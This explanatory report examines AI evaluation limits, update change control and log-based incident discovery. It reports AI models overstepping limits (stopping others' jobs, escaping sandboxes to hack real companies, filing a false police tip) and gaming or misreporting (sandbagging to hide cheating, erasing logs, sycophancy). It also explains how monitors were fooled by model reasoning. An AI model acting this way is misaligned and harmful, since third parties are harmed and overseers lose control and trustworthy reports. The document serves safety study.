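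Anthropic ran into both problems, too few trials and unrealistic ones, when it checked an early version of Mythos Preview before letting staff use it widely as an agent. Over 24 hours, a team ran about a dozen sets of tests, found no sign of coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead. Staff later saw a few dozen significant incidents. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job, and it also stopped everyone else's similar jobs, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic concluded that the check had missed the most concerning behaviours, which appeared only in monitored internal use. These behaviours were rare, the automated tester had trouble imitating very long sessions, and the small group with access could not try as wide a variety of tasks as the whole staff.

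### Hazards off the list and half-hearted attempts

An evaluation covers only the threats that someone wrote down. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests for comparing models, and found that 81% test only for known risks, with test material fixed in advance. Another 33 benchmarks search for new forms of a known risk, and only two look for kinds of failure that nobody had anticipated. The researchers recommend that all benchmark developers state what their tests leave out, but only 34% of the benchmarks were explicit about the risks involved.

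A developer may also leave testing for a known threat to others. Anthropic ran no chemical-weapons tests of its own on Opus 4, so that it could concentrate on biology, and relied on analysis by British and American government institutes. This is reasonable if the institutes test thoroughly, but readers of the system card can't tell whether they did.

Even for a threat on the list, a low score may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. Scores depend partly on how much text testers let the model read and write during a task. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that older models stop improving early on AISI's network attack, while the newest ones still gain steeply after a million tokens (the word fragments that models process). A test that stops at a million tokens would therefore underestimate the newest models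 most. The article also reports that an earlier version of Mythos failed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, but a later version completed it in three of ten attempts, so the earlier result was soon out of date as evidence about Mythos models.

Small details of a test can affect its results in unexpected ways. When Anthropic removed the two most useful flaws from its Firefox test, an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored higher. Anthropic suspects that the model had been recognising those flaws as promising but failing to exploit them, and that without them it explored further and found others it could use. In one of Opus 4's virology assignments, the ordinary version outscored the versions without refusal training, which testers use to avoid underestimating a model. Anthropic reported the best score from several versions, which gives some protection against such underestimates.

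### Models that recognise a test

AI models can sometimes tell that they are in a test, so a model could behave well only while it is being tested. Anthropic looked for signs of this awareness in Mythos Preview with a tool that turns the model's internal activity into short English descriptions. These descriptions can include false details, but in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, they showed signs that the model was considering whether it was in a test. Usually the model wrote nothing to that effect.

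The tool found such signs in 7.6% of individual test replies, compared with about 0.3% of some 2,700 replies in real coding work by Anthropic's staff. Part of the gap may arise because the tests involve more dramatic situations than everyday coding, but the gap also suggests that many tests still look like tests.

To find out whether recognising a test affects behaviour, the researchers weakened the internal signals associated with that recognition in an earlier version of the model. Misbehaviour rose moderately, mostly because the model became more willing to help with misuse. Deception and power-seeking changed little, and the overall rate of misbehaviour stayed below that of the unmodified Opus 4.6. Test recognition had therefore made the results look somewhat better than they should, but it had not hidden completely different behaviour.

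If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, the trials it recognises will all make its behaviour look better than it otherwise is. This is a worse problem for the 3/*n* bound than having too few trials, because running more trials doesn't fix it.

A model might also underperform on purpose, for instance to avoid the restrictions that would follow a high score on a dangerous task. Anthropic had another model screen 1,000 transcripts from its tests of Mythos Preview's dangerous capabilities, and researchers read the 20 that it flagged. They found one possible case, in which Mythos Preview found a way to cheat on a machine-learning task and deliberately submitted a less accurate answer because a nearly perfect one would look suspicious. Its written reasoning suggests that it was hiding the cheating rather than its ability. In four other cases, the model found a way to cheat, declined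 to use it and scored lower as a result. That is good behaviour, but it leads the tests to understate the model's ability.

Finding one possible case in 1,000 is reassuring only if the screening reliably catches real cases. If it catches a fraction *d* of them and flags none in *n* trials, the upper bound on their rate is 3/(*n* × *d*), so missing half of them doubles the bound. Nobody knows *d* for a model that conceals its reasons well, because the screening relies on what the model writes.

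Some evidence suggests that the models of early 2026 could not reliably hide dangerous behavior or capabilities from tests. A model might misbehave so rarely that a few thousand tests would miss it but millions of users would encounter it. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to take a harmless action 1% of the time. Without help, it never took the action in 4,000 trials. With a suggested method for making random choices, it did so 18 times, or 0.45%. In a pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic (2025) argued that Opus 4 could hardly have faked its weaknesses, because it would have had to plan the deception without writing any of it down. In the same report, Anthropic expects that models in the near future may be able to subvert many of these assessments, and calls two newer models' recognition of tests a warning sign.

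### What writing it down adds

A developer could do all this testing without keeping a proper record and still find the same abilities, but other people would have less reason to trust its conclusions and less chance of correcting them.

Because Anthropic published the 2.8 threshold, readers can see that Opus 4 fell below it and decide whether the company was right to act anyway. Records also make later comparisons possible. After Deloitte changed its grading scheme for the planning trial, it produced a new figure of 1.53 for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 under the scheme used for Opus 4. Otherwise, part of the apparent rise between the models might have come from the change in grading.

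A written argument also gives critics specific claims to challenge. Anthropic sent its sabotage report to an internal team of critics and to METR, an outside evaluation organisation. Both read the passages omitted from the public version and commented on whether the omissions were justified. Anthropic revised the text after the reviews, mainly to make it clearer. It acknowledged in the report that it lacked high confidence in how well it had drawn out the model's ability to deceive, and that better prompting might noticeably raise the scores.

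Some findings are too dangerous to publish straight away. When Carlini and colleagues described Mythos Preview's abilities, software makers had fixed less than 1% of the flaws it had found. For some of the unfixed flaws, the researchers published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. If the document is altered, its hash changes. Once the researchers release the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had the finding in April 2026. This stops the company from inventing or improving the finding later, but it doesn't prove that the finding is correct.

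Documentation is less useful when the evidence is subjective. Anthropic acknowledges that its assessments increasingly depend on subjective judgment, because Mythos Preview does so well on many of the tests with objective scores. For example, its conclusion that the model could not dramatically speed up AI research rested mainly on staff's experience of working with it. Outsiders can read that conclusion and disagree with it, but they can't repeat the staff's experience the way AISI could run its own simulated attack.

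## What does change control catch when a model is updated?

An evaluation describes one version of a system, and developers update popular systems often. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of its GPT-4o model in about a year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Change control is supposed to stop an update from introducing new hazards. In the cases that AI companies have described publicly, it caught problems that developers had already decided to measure, but missed most others until users complained.

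### The steps

Suppose the pharmacy wants its chatbot to give shorter answers. Before changing anything, the firm sets a baseline, which is the exact version and settings now in use and their test results. An engineer then records her proposal to add a line telling the chatbot to answer in under 60 words, along with her reason for it. Someone else reviews the proposal. A pharmacist might point out that answers about painkillers often end with a warning about alcohol, which a shorter answer could omit.

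Next, the firm runs the same questions on the old and new versions and compares the results. If the new version does no worse, the firm gives it to perhaps 1% of customers, watches for harmful answers and complaints, and then expands the release in stages. It keeps the old version ready so that it can switch back (a rollback), and decides in advance what would trigger the switch. Review can catch a problem that no test covers. Staged release and rollback limit how many people a bad update reaches and for how long, but they don't prevent one.

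The baseline also needs maintenance. OpenAI (2026) updated some of its alignment tests and added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions, according to the change log in the model's system card. Without those results, OpenAI could not fairly compare a later model with GPT-6 Astra on the new tests. The log also lists corrections to some of the model's scores on a set of health questions, which OpenAI made because it had configured the test wrongly.

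### Why a small edit can change everything

In ordinary software, an engineer can often trace which parts of a program use the code she changed and retest those. Even this method can fail. The National Research Council gives the example of guidance software that worked on the Ariane 4 rocket but failed catastrophically on Ariane 5, where its assumptions about operating conditions no longer held.

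Nobody can reliably list the functions that a change to a language model will affect. Retraining adjusts the network that produces every answer, and the system prompt, which contains the model's standing instructions, applies to every conversation.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless example. While training ChatGPT for its optional "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors about creatures. Mentions of goblins and gremlins rose in Nerdy replies and, by nearly the same proportion, in replies without the Nerdy instructions. An engineer asked to predict the reward's effects would reasonably have expected it to change only Nerdy replies. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. No test score fell, so nothing pointed to the change responsible.

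Rollback didn't fully work either. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5, which never had it, mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. Some of GPT-5.5's training examples mentioned them, and its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. A developer can restore an old version of a model in a day, but a habit that has entered the training data can return in the next model.

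### GPT-4o: good numbers and uneasy testers

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two accounts of the incident.

In that account, the cause was too much attention to short-term feedback. The second account, from 2 May, describes a combination of causes. During reinforcement learning, a stage of training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened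 the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI tested the combined model before release. Results on its standard tests of maths, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of other users, and they seemed to like it. Expert testers also talked to the model, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, and its published principles for model behaviour discouraged it, but none of its release tests measured it.

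OpenAI therefore had to decide whether a few experts' unease was reason enough to hold back an update with good metrics, and it chose to release the update. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

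The testing failed in two ways. It didn't include a test for sycophancy, which is easy to fix once someone notices. The A/B test worked as designed but measured the wrong thing, because it judged the model partly by thumbs-up ratings, the same kind OpenAI had just used to train it. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, so a larger trial would probably have made OpenAI more confident in a bad update.

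Before this, the tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, while tests of hallucination and deception mainly tracked progress. OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgment and the A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, sometimes let volunteers try models early, and announce small updates and their known limitations.

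The new sycophancy tests cover a hazard that OpenAI now knows about. The rule on testers' judgment could catch more, since people can sense problems that nobody has named yet. But for the rule to work, managers have to be willing to delay a popular update because of a tester's hunch, even though hunches will sometimes be wrong.

### Grok: one change bypassed review, another revived old instructions

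On 14 May 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change had circumvented the company's existing review process for prompt changes.

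An employee who can skip the review can presumably skip the tests too, so better tests would not have helped. The remedy for a bypassed control is a technical lock that blocks a new prompt until a second person approves it. xAI promised measures to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It also promised to publish Grok's prompts and have a team monitor its answers around the clock. But outsiders had little basis for judging the repair. VentureBeat noted that the company didn't explain exactly what had changed or how the change got past the approval process. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* added that xAI had not disclosed what happened to the people involved.

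In the July failure, by contrast, an update to code "upstream" of Grok went live at about 11 p.m. on 7 July and unexpectedly restored old instructions, according to xAI's explanation quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). One instruction described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to keep the reply engaging. Grok then praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies, sometimes without prompting. When users had already posted hate speech in a thread, the instructions led Grok to reinforce it.

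xAI noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July, but the update stayed live for 16 hours in all, so at least three more hours passed before the company disabled the bot. Staff identified the responsible lines by ablation, which means removing parts of the instructions and seeing what changes. xAI doesn't mention a bypassed review this time. A useful control would have been a check of the complete instructions reaching the model after each code change, followed by a trial on hostile posts. The company's account doesn't show that it had either.

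Publishing the prompts, one of the remedies from May, was little help against instructions that returned through other code, but it did let people see a separate change. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had openly told Grok over the preceding holiday weekend to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI blamed the old instructions for what followed, but the two changes were so similar and so close together that outsiders can't easily separate their effects.

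### Claude Code: three changes that passed the checks

A 2026 case involved more checks and still took weeks to resolve. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained for over a month that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes.

| Change | Effect | Time until reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March: lower default reasoning effort | Users found the tool less intelligent | 34 days |
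| 26 March: clear old reasoning once after an idle hour | A bug cleared it on every later turn, so the model forgot why it was doing things | 15 days |
| 16 April: instruction to write less | Worse code | 4 days |

This was mainly a failure of quality, though Fortune (2026) reported that some cybersecurity professionals thought the decline in the code could be dangerous.

Anthropic's tests of the first change showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. It thought users would accept the trade-off, but they didn't. More tests would not have corrected this, because the mistake was about what users wanted.

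The bug in the second change got past several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce inside the company, and one of them hid the bug in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use exactly the version that customers get, which applies the rule that the tested system should be the deployed one. When Anthropic had two of its models review the faulty code with enough surrounding code for context, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 didn't.

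The third change was a short addition to the system prompt that included an instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words". Anthropic wrote it because its new model, Opus 4.7, was wordy, but the addition also affected two older models. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. Anthropic removed the prompt's lines one by one and ran a broader set of tests only after the complaints. One of those tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic immediately reversed the change.

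Anthropic now promises to run broad tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also promises a waiting period, followed by a gradual release, for any change that might reduce intelligence. It says user reports allowed it to find and fix the problems. For all three changes, the early steps of change control failed or gave the wrong result, and Anthropic relied on complaints and its ability to reverse the change.

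### How small a decline can tests detect?

Even when a developer measures the right behaviour, it may not run enough tests to see a change. Suppose the old version of a model fails in 1% of runs and the new one in 2%. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which statisticians call 80% power. It also accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates, each version needs about this many runs:

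*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The developer therefore needs 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300, runs per version. With only 500 runs per version, the developer would expect about five failures from the old version and ten from the new one, and would detect the doubling only about a quarter of the time, so a report of "no significant decline" would be very weak evidence that the new version is no worse.

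Rarer failures and smaller changes need many more runs.

| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Runs needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.001% | 0.002% | 2.4 million |
| 1% | 1.1% | 163,000 |

The last row shows why the baseline should stay fixed over several updates. Few developers will run 163,000 tests to detect a rise from 1% to 1.1%. If ten updates in a row each raise the failure rate by a tenth, it goes from 1% to 2.6%. A developer that compares each version only with the previous one will probably never see a clear increase. Comparing the tenth update with the original version would take only about 1,100 runs of each.

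Ordinary quality tests also need many runs to detect a small drop. If the 3% drop in Claude Code meant that the share of tasks completed fell from 70% to 67%, Anthropic would have needed about 3,800 runs per version to detect it reliably.

Testing more behaviours produces more false alarms. A developer that compares 50 behaviours at the 5% level should expect two or three to seem different by chance. It can lower the false-alarm rate, for example to 0.1% per behaviour, but then it needs about 5,000 runs per version to detect a rise in one behaviour from 1% to 2%, or 250,000 runs of the new version for all 50. Developers can manage with somewhat fewer runs by giving both versions the same questions, since differences between questions then matter less. But more runs don't help detect failures that the tests don't measure, and OpenAI's April 2025 tests didn't measure sycophancy.

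### An update that tests stopped

When tests do cover a behaviour that has got worse, they can catch the problem before release, as they later did at OpenAI. In September 2026, the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had been expected to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). The model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, one on staying within the task the user had authorised and the other on accurately reporting what it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes the company's judgment that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

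*OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays the *Wall Street Journal*'s report that the model was less lazy, but would push ahead without asking permission and sometimes use outside tools even when this might be unsafe. An overall score could have hidden this trade-off, but comparing each behaviour separately revealed it before customers encountered it.

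This is the strongest evidence for change control among these cases, and it fits OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o update that deception could block a release. But OpenAI was also under heavy public scrutiny after incidents involving its agents that summer, and it might have released the same model under less scrutiny. The press reports give no scores, so outsiders can't judge how large the decline was or whether a model with a slightly smaller one would have passed.

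### What regulators require

Regulators have to decide which updates need a new approval. Makers might put off useful repairs if every update needed one, but without any such requirement, a product could gradually become something that nobody had approved.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a medical device manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop, test and release them, and their possible benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. The manufacturer therefore has to commit to its tests and pass marks before it sees the results.

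This suits software with a narrow task. A company whose product looks for tumours in scans can plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner, and promise to release the new version only if it finds at least as many tumours as before with no more false alarms. A plan for a general chatbot would be much weaker, because the developer would have to predict which behaviours each change might affect. If OpenAI had written such a plan around the tests it used in April 2025, the GPT-4o update would probably have satisfied it.

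Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change, made after the system goes on the market, that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count as substantial modifications. But a provider that doesn't realise an update has made its system less accurate or less robust won't know that it needs a new assessment.

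Neither rule would have covered the updates to ChatGPT, Grok or Claude Code, which are not medical devices and do not generally count as high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat the original provider's later training as part of the same model's life, so the provider's duties continue through updates. Another company that modifies the model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, so rewriting a system prompt, which uses no training compute, would not normally make it one.

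## Do logs and traceability let a developer find what it missed?

A developer that keeps records of what its system did can find hazards that testing missed. In July 2026, Anthropic searched its test records and discovered that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations, starting in April. It began looking only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. The records showed what the models had done much more clearly than why they had done it.

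### Logs, lineage and requirements

A log records what a system did. An AI agent works through a task in many steps, and its log is usually a transcript of its instructions, its written reasoning, and each action it took with the result. At the pharmacy, a log would let the firm look up exactly what the chatbot told a customer on a given day.

Lineage is the history of the data, code and settings that produced each version of a model. Anthropic relied on it in February 2026, when Mythos Preview, still in training, began writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company saw this as a sign of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well in training without doing the task. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the exercises and resumed from an earlier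 saved version. Without that version, it would have had to restart from further back or try to train the habit away.

Requirements tracing links each thing a system must do to the part that does it and the test that checks it. Makers of critical aircraft software, for example, have to show which code implements each requirement and account for any code that isn't tied to one. If a function fails, their engineers know which code to check.

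Requirements tracing largely fails for trained networks, because nobody builds a separate part for each requirement. Suppose the pharmacy requires that a pharmacist answer all questions about children's doses. If an engineer wrote this rule as a filter, anyone can find it in the code. But no particular piece of code keeps the model from confusing two drugs with similar names. Training adjusts a huge number of values until the model's answers improve, and many of those values also help produce its grammar and arithmetic. The engineer can link the requirement to a test, but not to a component that she could inspect and repair separately.

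Requirements tracing still works for the ordinary equipment around a model, and Anthropic could have used it for the tests in which its models broke into real systems. Those tests were supposed to run without internet access. Tracing that requirement would have meant linking it to a network setting, and then to a check that the setting worked. The model's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but the connection was open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which built the tests, knew. Anthropic concedes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that checking the connections carefully beforehand would have helped expose the problem sooner. The company now asks its testing partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

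### OpenAI had alerts but didn't understand them

OpenAI's incident happened during an internal test of how well its models could attack software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. The models got out of their isolated environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

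OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks, according to the company's technical report on the incident. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked an internal service offline, a second alert led responders to discover that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, made repairs and let the tests resume on 7 July. Agents reached the public internet the next day.

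People read the logs in this case, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise the significance of the agents' messages to each other, and each group of responders dealt mainly with the immediate fault. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without any help from OpenAI. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed it to an autonomous AI agent system, without naming a developer. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Another alert on 19 July led OpenAI staff to investigate the cybersecurity test again, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials.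 Its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. The companies established the connection by comparing their records, which neither could have done alone.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July. A week later, it added that its continuing review had found that its models had entered a few accounts on other services, some during other evaluations.

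### Anthropic's searches

On 23 July, Anthropic began its own review to look for test runs in which Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. It found some possible cases that day and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day, it had identified three incidents among 141,006 runs.

In one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, and used what it obtained to enter a security company's infrastructure. In the third, an internal research model broke into a company's system but stopped when it concluded the target was real. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

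In August, while gathering transcripts for METR's upcoming independent investigation of the incidents, Anthropic found another set of runs with internet access that its first search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked real systems. In its follow-up of 9 September, Anthropic explained that it had relied on AI agents for the first search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly.

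Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

This is reassuring, but finding four known incidents is a weak test of a search. If a search catches each incident independently with probability *r*, it will catch all four with probability *r*⁴. This equals 5% when *r* ≈ 0.47, so a search that misses about half of all incidents would still have a 5% chance of finding these four. The people who designed the wide search also knew beforehand what the four looked like.

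A developer could better measure how many incidents its search misses by hiding invented ones in the archive, as Littlewood and colleagues did with faults in railway software. If the search found all 60 planted incidents, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 5% under the 3/*n* rule. That bound would apply to real incidents only if the invented ones were just as hard to find.

Other organisations also searched their records. METR (2026) did an initial scan of its own evaluations and reported at the end of August that it had no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

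### Why nobody noticed earlier

Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. The three incidents it found in July involved six of the 141,006 runs. A random 1% sample of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. The reviewer would still have had to recognise what had happened.

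Sampling works much better when misbehaviour is common. The UK's AISI also tested Mythos 5, with internet access deliberately switched on, and reported its results on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anyone who read ten of the 43 transcripts at random would have had a 93% chance of seeing at least one of those nine.

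Anthropic's mistaken belief that its models had no internet access in its test environments probably also delayed discovery, because it gave the company little reason to search the logs for attacks on real companies. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic knew what to look for in records it already had, and it found three cases within two days.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July, another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It wrote on the police department's form that it recalled seeing someone who matched "the description" near the scene. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting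 anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, according to the police. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) confirms that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". They also had a record of the tip, but Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they found it only after Anthropic contacted them. Their system had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the homicide investigators.

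*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October 2026, includes this tip among several kinds of unintended action, some of which involved other US government websites. Anthropic judged that these actions had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the break-ins, but Fortune reports that it said it was changing its training to make further misbehaviour less likely.

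| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the developer found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 7–9 days |
| Three break-ins by Anthropic's models | April at the earliest | 24 July | up to three or four months |
| Fourth break-in by an Anthropic model | January | August | about seven months |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |

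### How much credit the records deserve

Anthropic would probably never have learned of its break-ins without the transcripts. The victims it contacted hadn't detected them. An automatic security system had removed Mythos 5's malicious software within an hour, but apparently this didn't lead anyone back to Anthropic. Keeping transcripts therefore seems to have been necessary for finding these incidents.

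Hugging Face, by contrast, detected the intrusion from its own records. OpenAI's logs helped identify the source and reconstruct what had happened, but they were not needed to detect the break-in.

It is also unclear how much of this success is due to risk management. Developers keep test transcripts for other reasons, such as scoring their models and finding faults in the tests, so Anthropic might well have had most of these records without a formal process. A process could have required it to search them regularly for specific kinds of harm. Anthropic's reviews before July evidently fell short of this, and the records of the January incident sat in its archive for about seven months. A competitor's public disclosure prompted the search that found the first three incidents, and Anthropic discovered the fourth while preparing files for an outside investigator.

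Since then, Anthropic has built a system that checks tests as they run. If a model tries to escape its environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic found that the system's monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in these incidents. But the company designed them after it knew what had happened, so the result is weaker evidence that they would catch different kinds of incidents in the future.

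### When a log includes the model's own explanation

An agent's transcript contains its reasoning as well as its actions, and that reasoning can help investigators or mislead them. In July, Anthropic largely accepted what its models had written. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, and the models repeatedly wrote that the systems they found were part of the exercise. Anthropic therefore described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour doesn't match what its developers intend.

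Anthropic revised this explanation in September. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue, and that the models were reckless in pursuing their task. It also says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on Claude's statements.

The change came partly from experiments that Anthropic could run only because it had the transcripts and the exact models that produced them. Researchers could restart a model partway through an incident, change the evidence it saw and observe what it did. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw individual results from the incident without the preceding transcript were much more likely to interpret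 them as signs of a real system. Opus 4.7, by contrast, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised this.

The reruns also undermined a hopeful finding from July, when Anthropic noted that its most recent model, the internal research model, stopped on its own once it realised that its target was real. When researchers restarted the model at that point, it backed off in only about 5.5% of attempts. The log was accurate, but it recorded an unusually good outcome, and an investigator with only the log can't tell whether the model would usually stop.

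Automated monitors can make the same mistake the investigators made in July. Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors, an AI model that reads transcripts after the fact, on the old incidents. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. But in the internal research model's incident, the monitor would probably have noticed nothing if the model hadn't written about the harm it had caused. To catch both kinds of case, a developer should probably have monitors read each transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without.

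A model may also interfere with the log. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to hide their cheating from the evaluator. Anthropic saw no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence in its four incidents. Even so, a developer that relies on logs should store them where the model can't change them.

### From the incident back to training

Anthropic had not found misbehaviour this severe in its audits before release. Those audits had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Once Anthropic had found this combination in the transcripts, it could build a test around it. In 150 simulated runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, 82% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31%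 of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because the automated tester tries to provoke misbehaviour. But with a rate as high as 82%, the problem in Mythos 5 would have been hard to miss if anyone had thought of this scenario before release.

Finding out where the behaviour came from was much harder. Anthropic first suspected that training had rewarded biased reasoning. It searched records of Mythos 5's training and found that, in about one in 4,000 episodes, the model had justified reckless, dishonest or destructive actions by saying that its surroundings were simulated, as they usually were in training. If training had been rewarding this habit, it should have become more common over time, but it became less common.

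Anthropic found a more promising lead in its earlier choice between two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained with exercises meant to teach the model to respect limits, and the other was not. In one such exercise, the task is impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model is rewarded only if it accepts this and doesn't try to get around the obstacle. Anthropic doubted the quality of these early exercises and had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The version trained without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Staff found this version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

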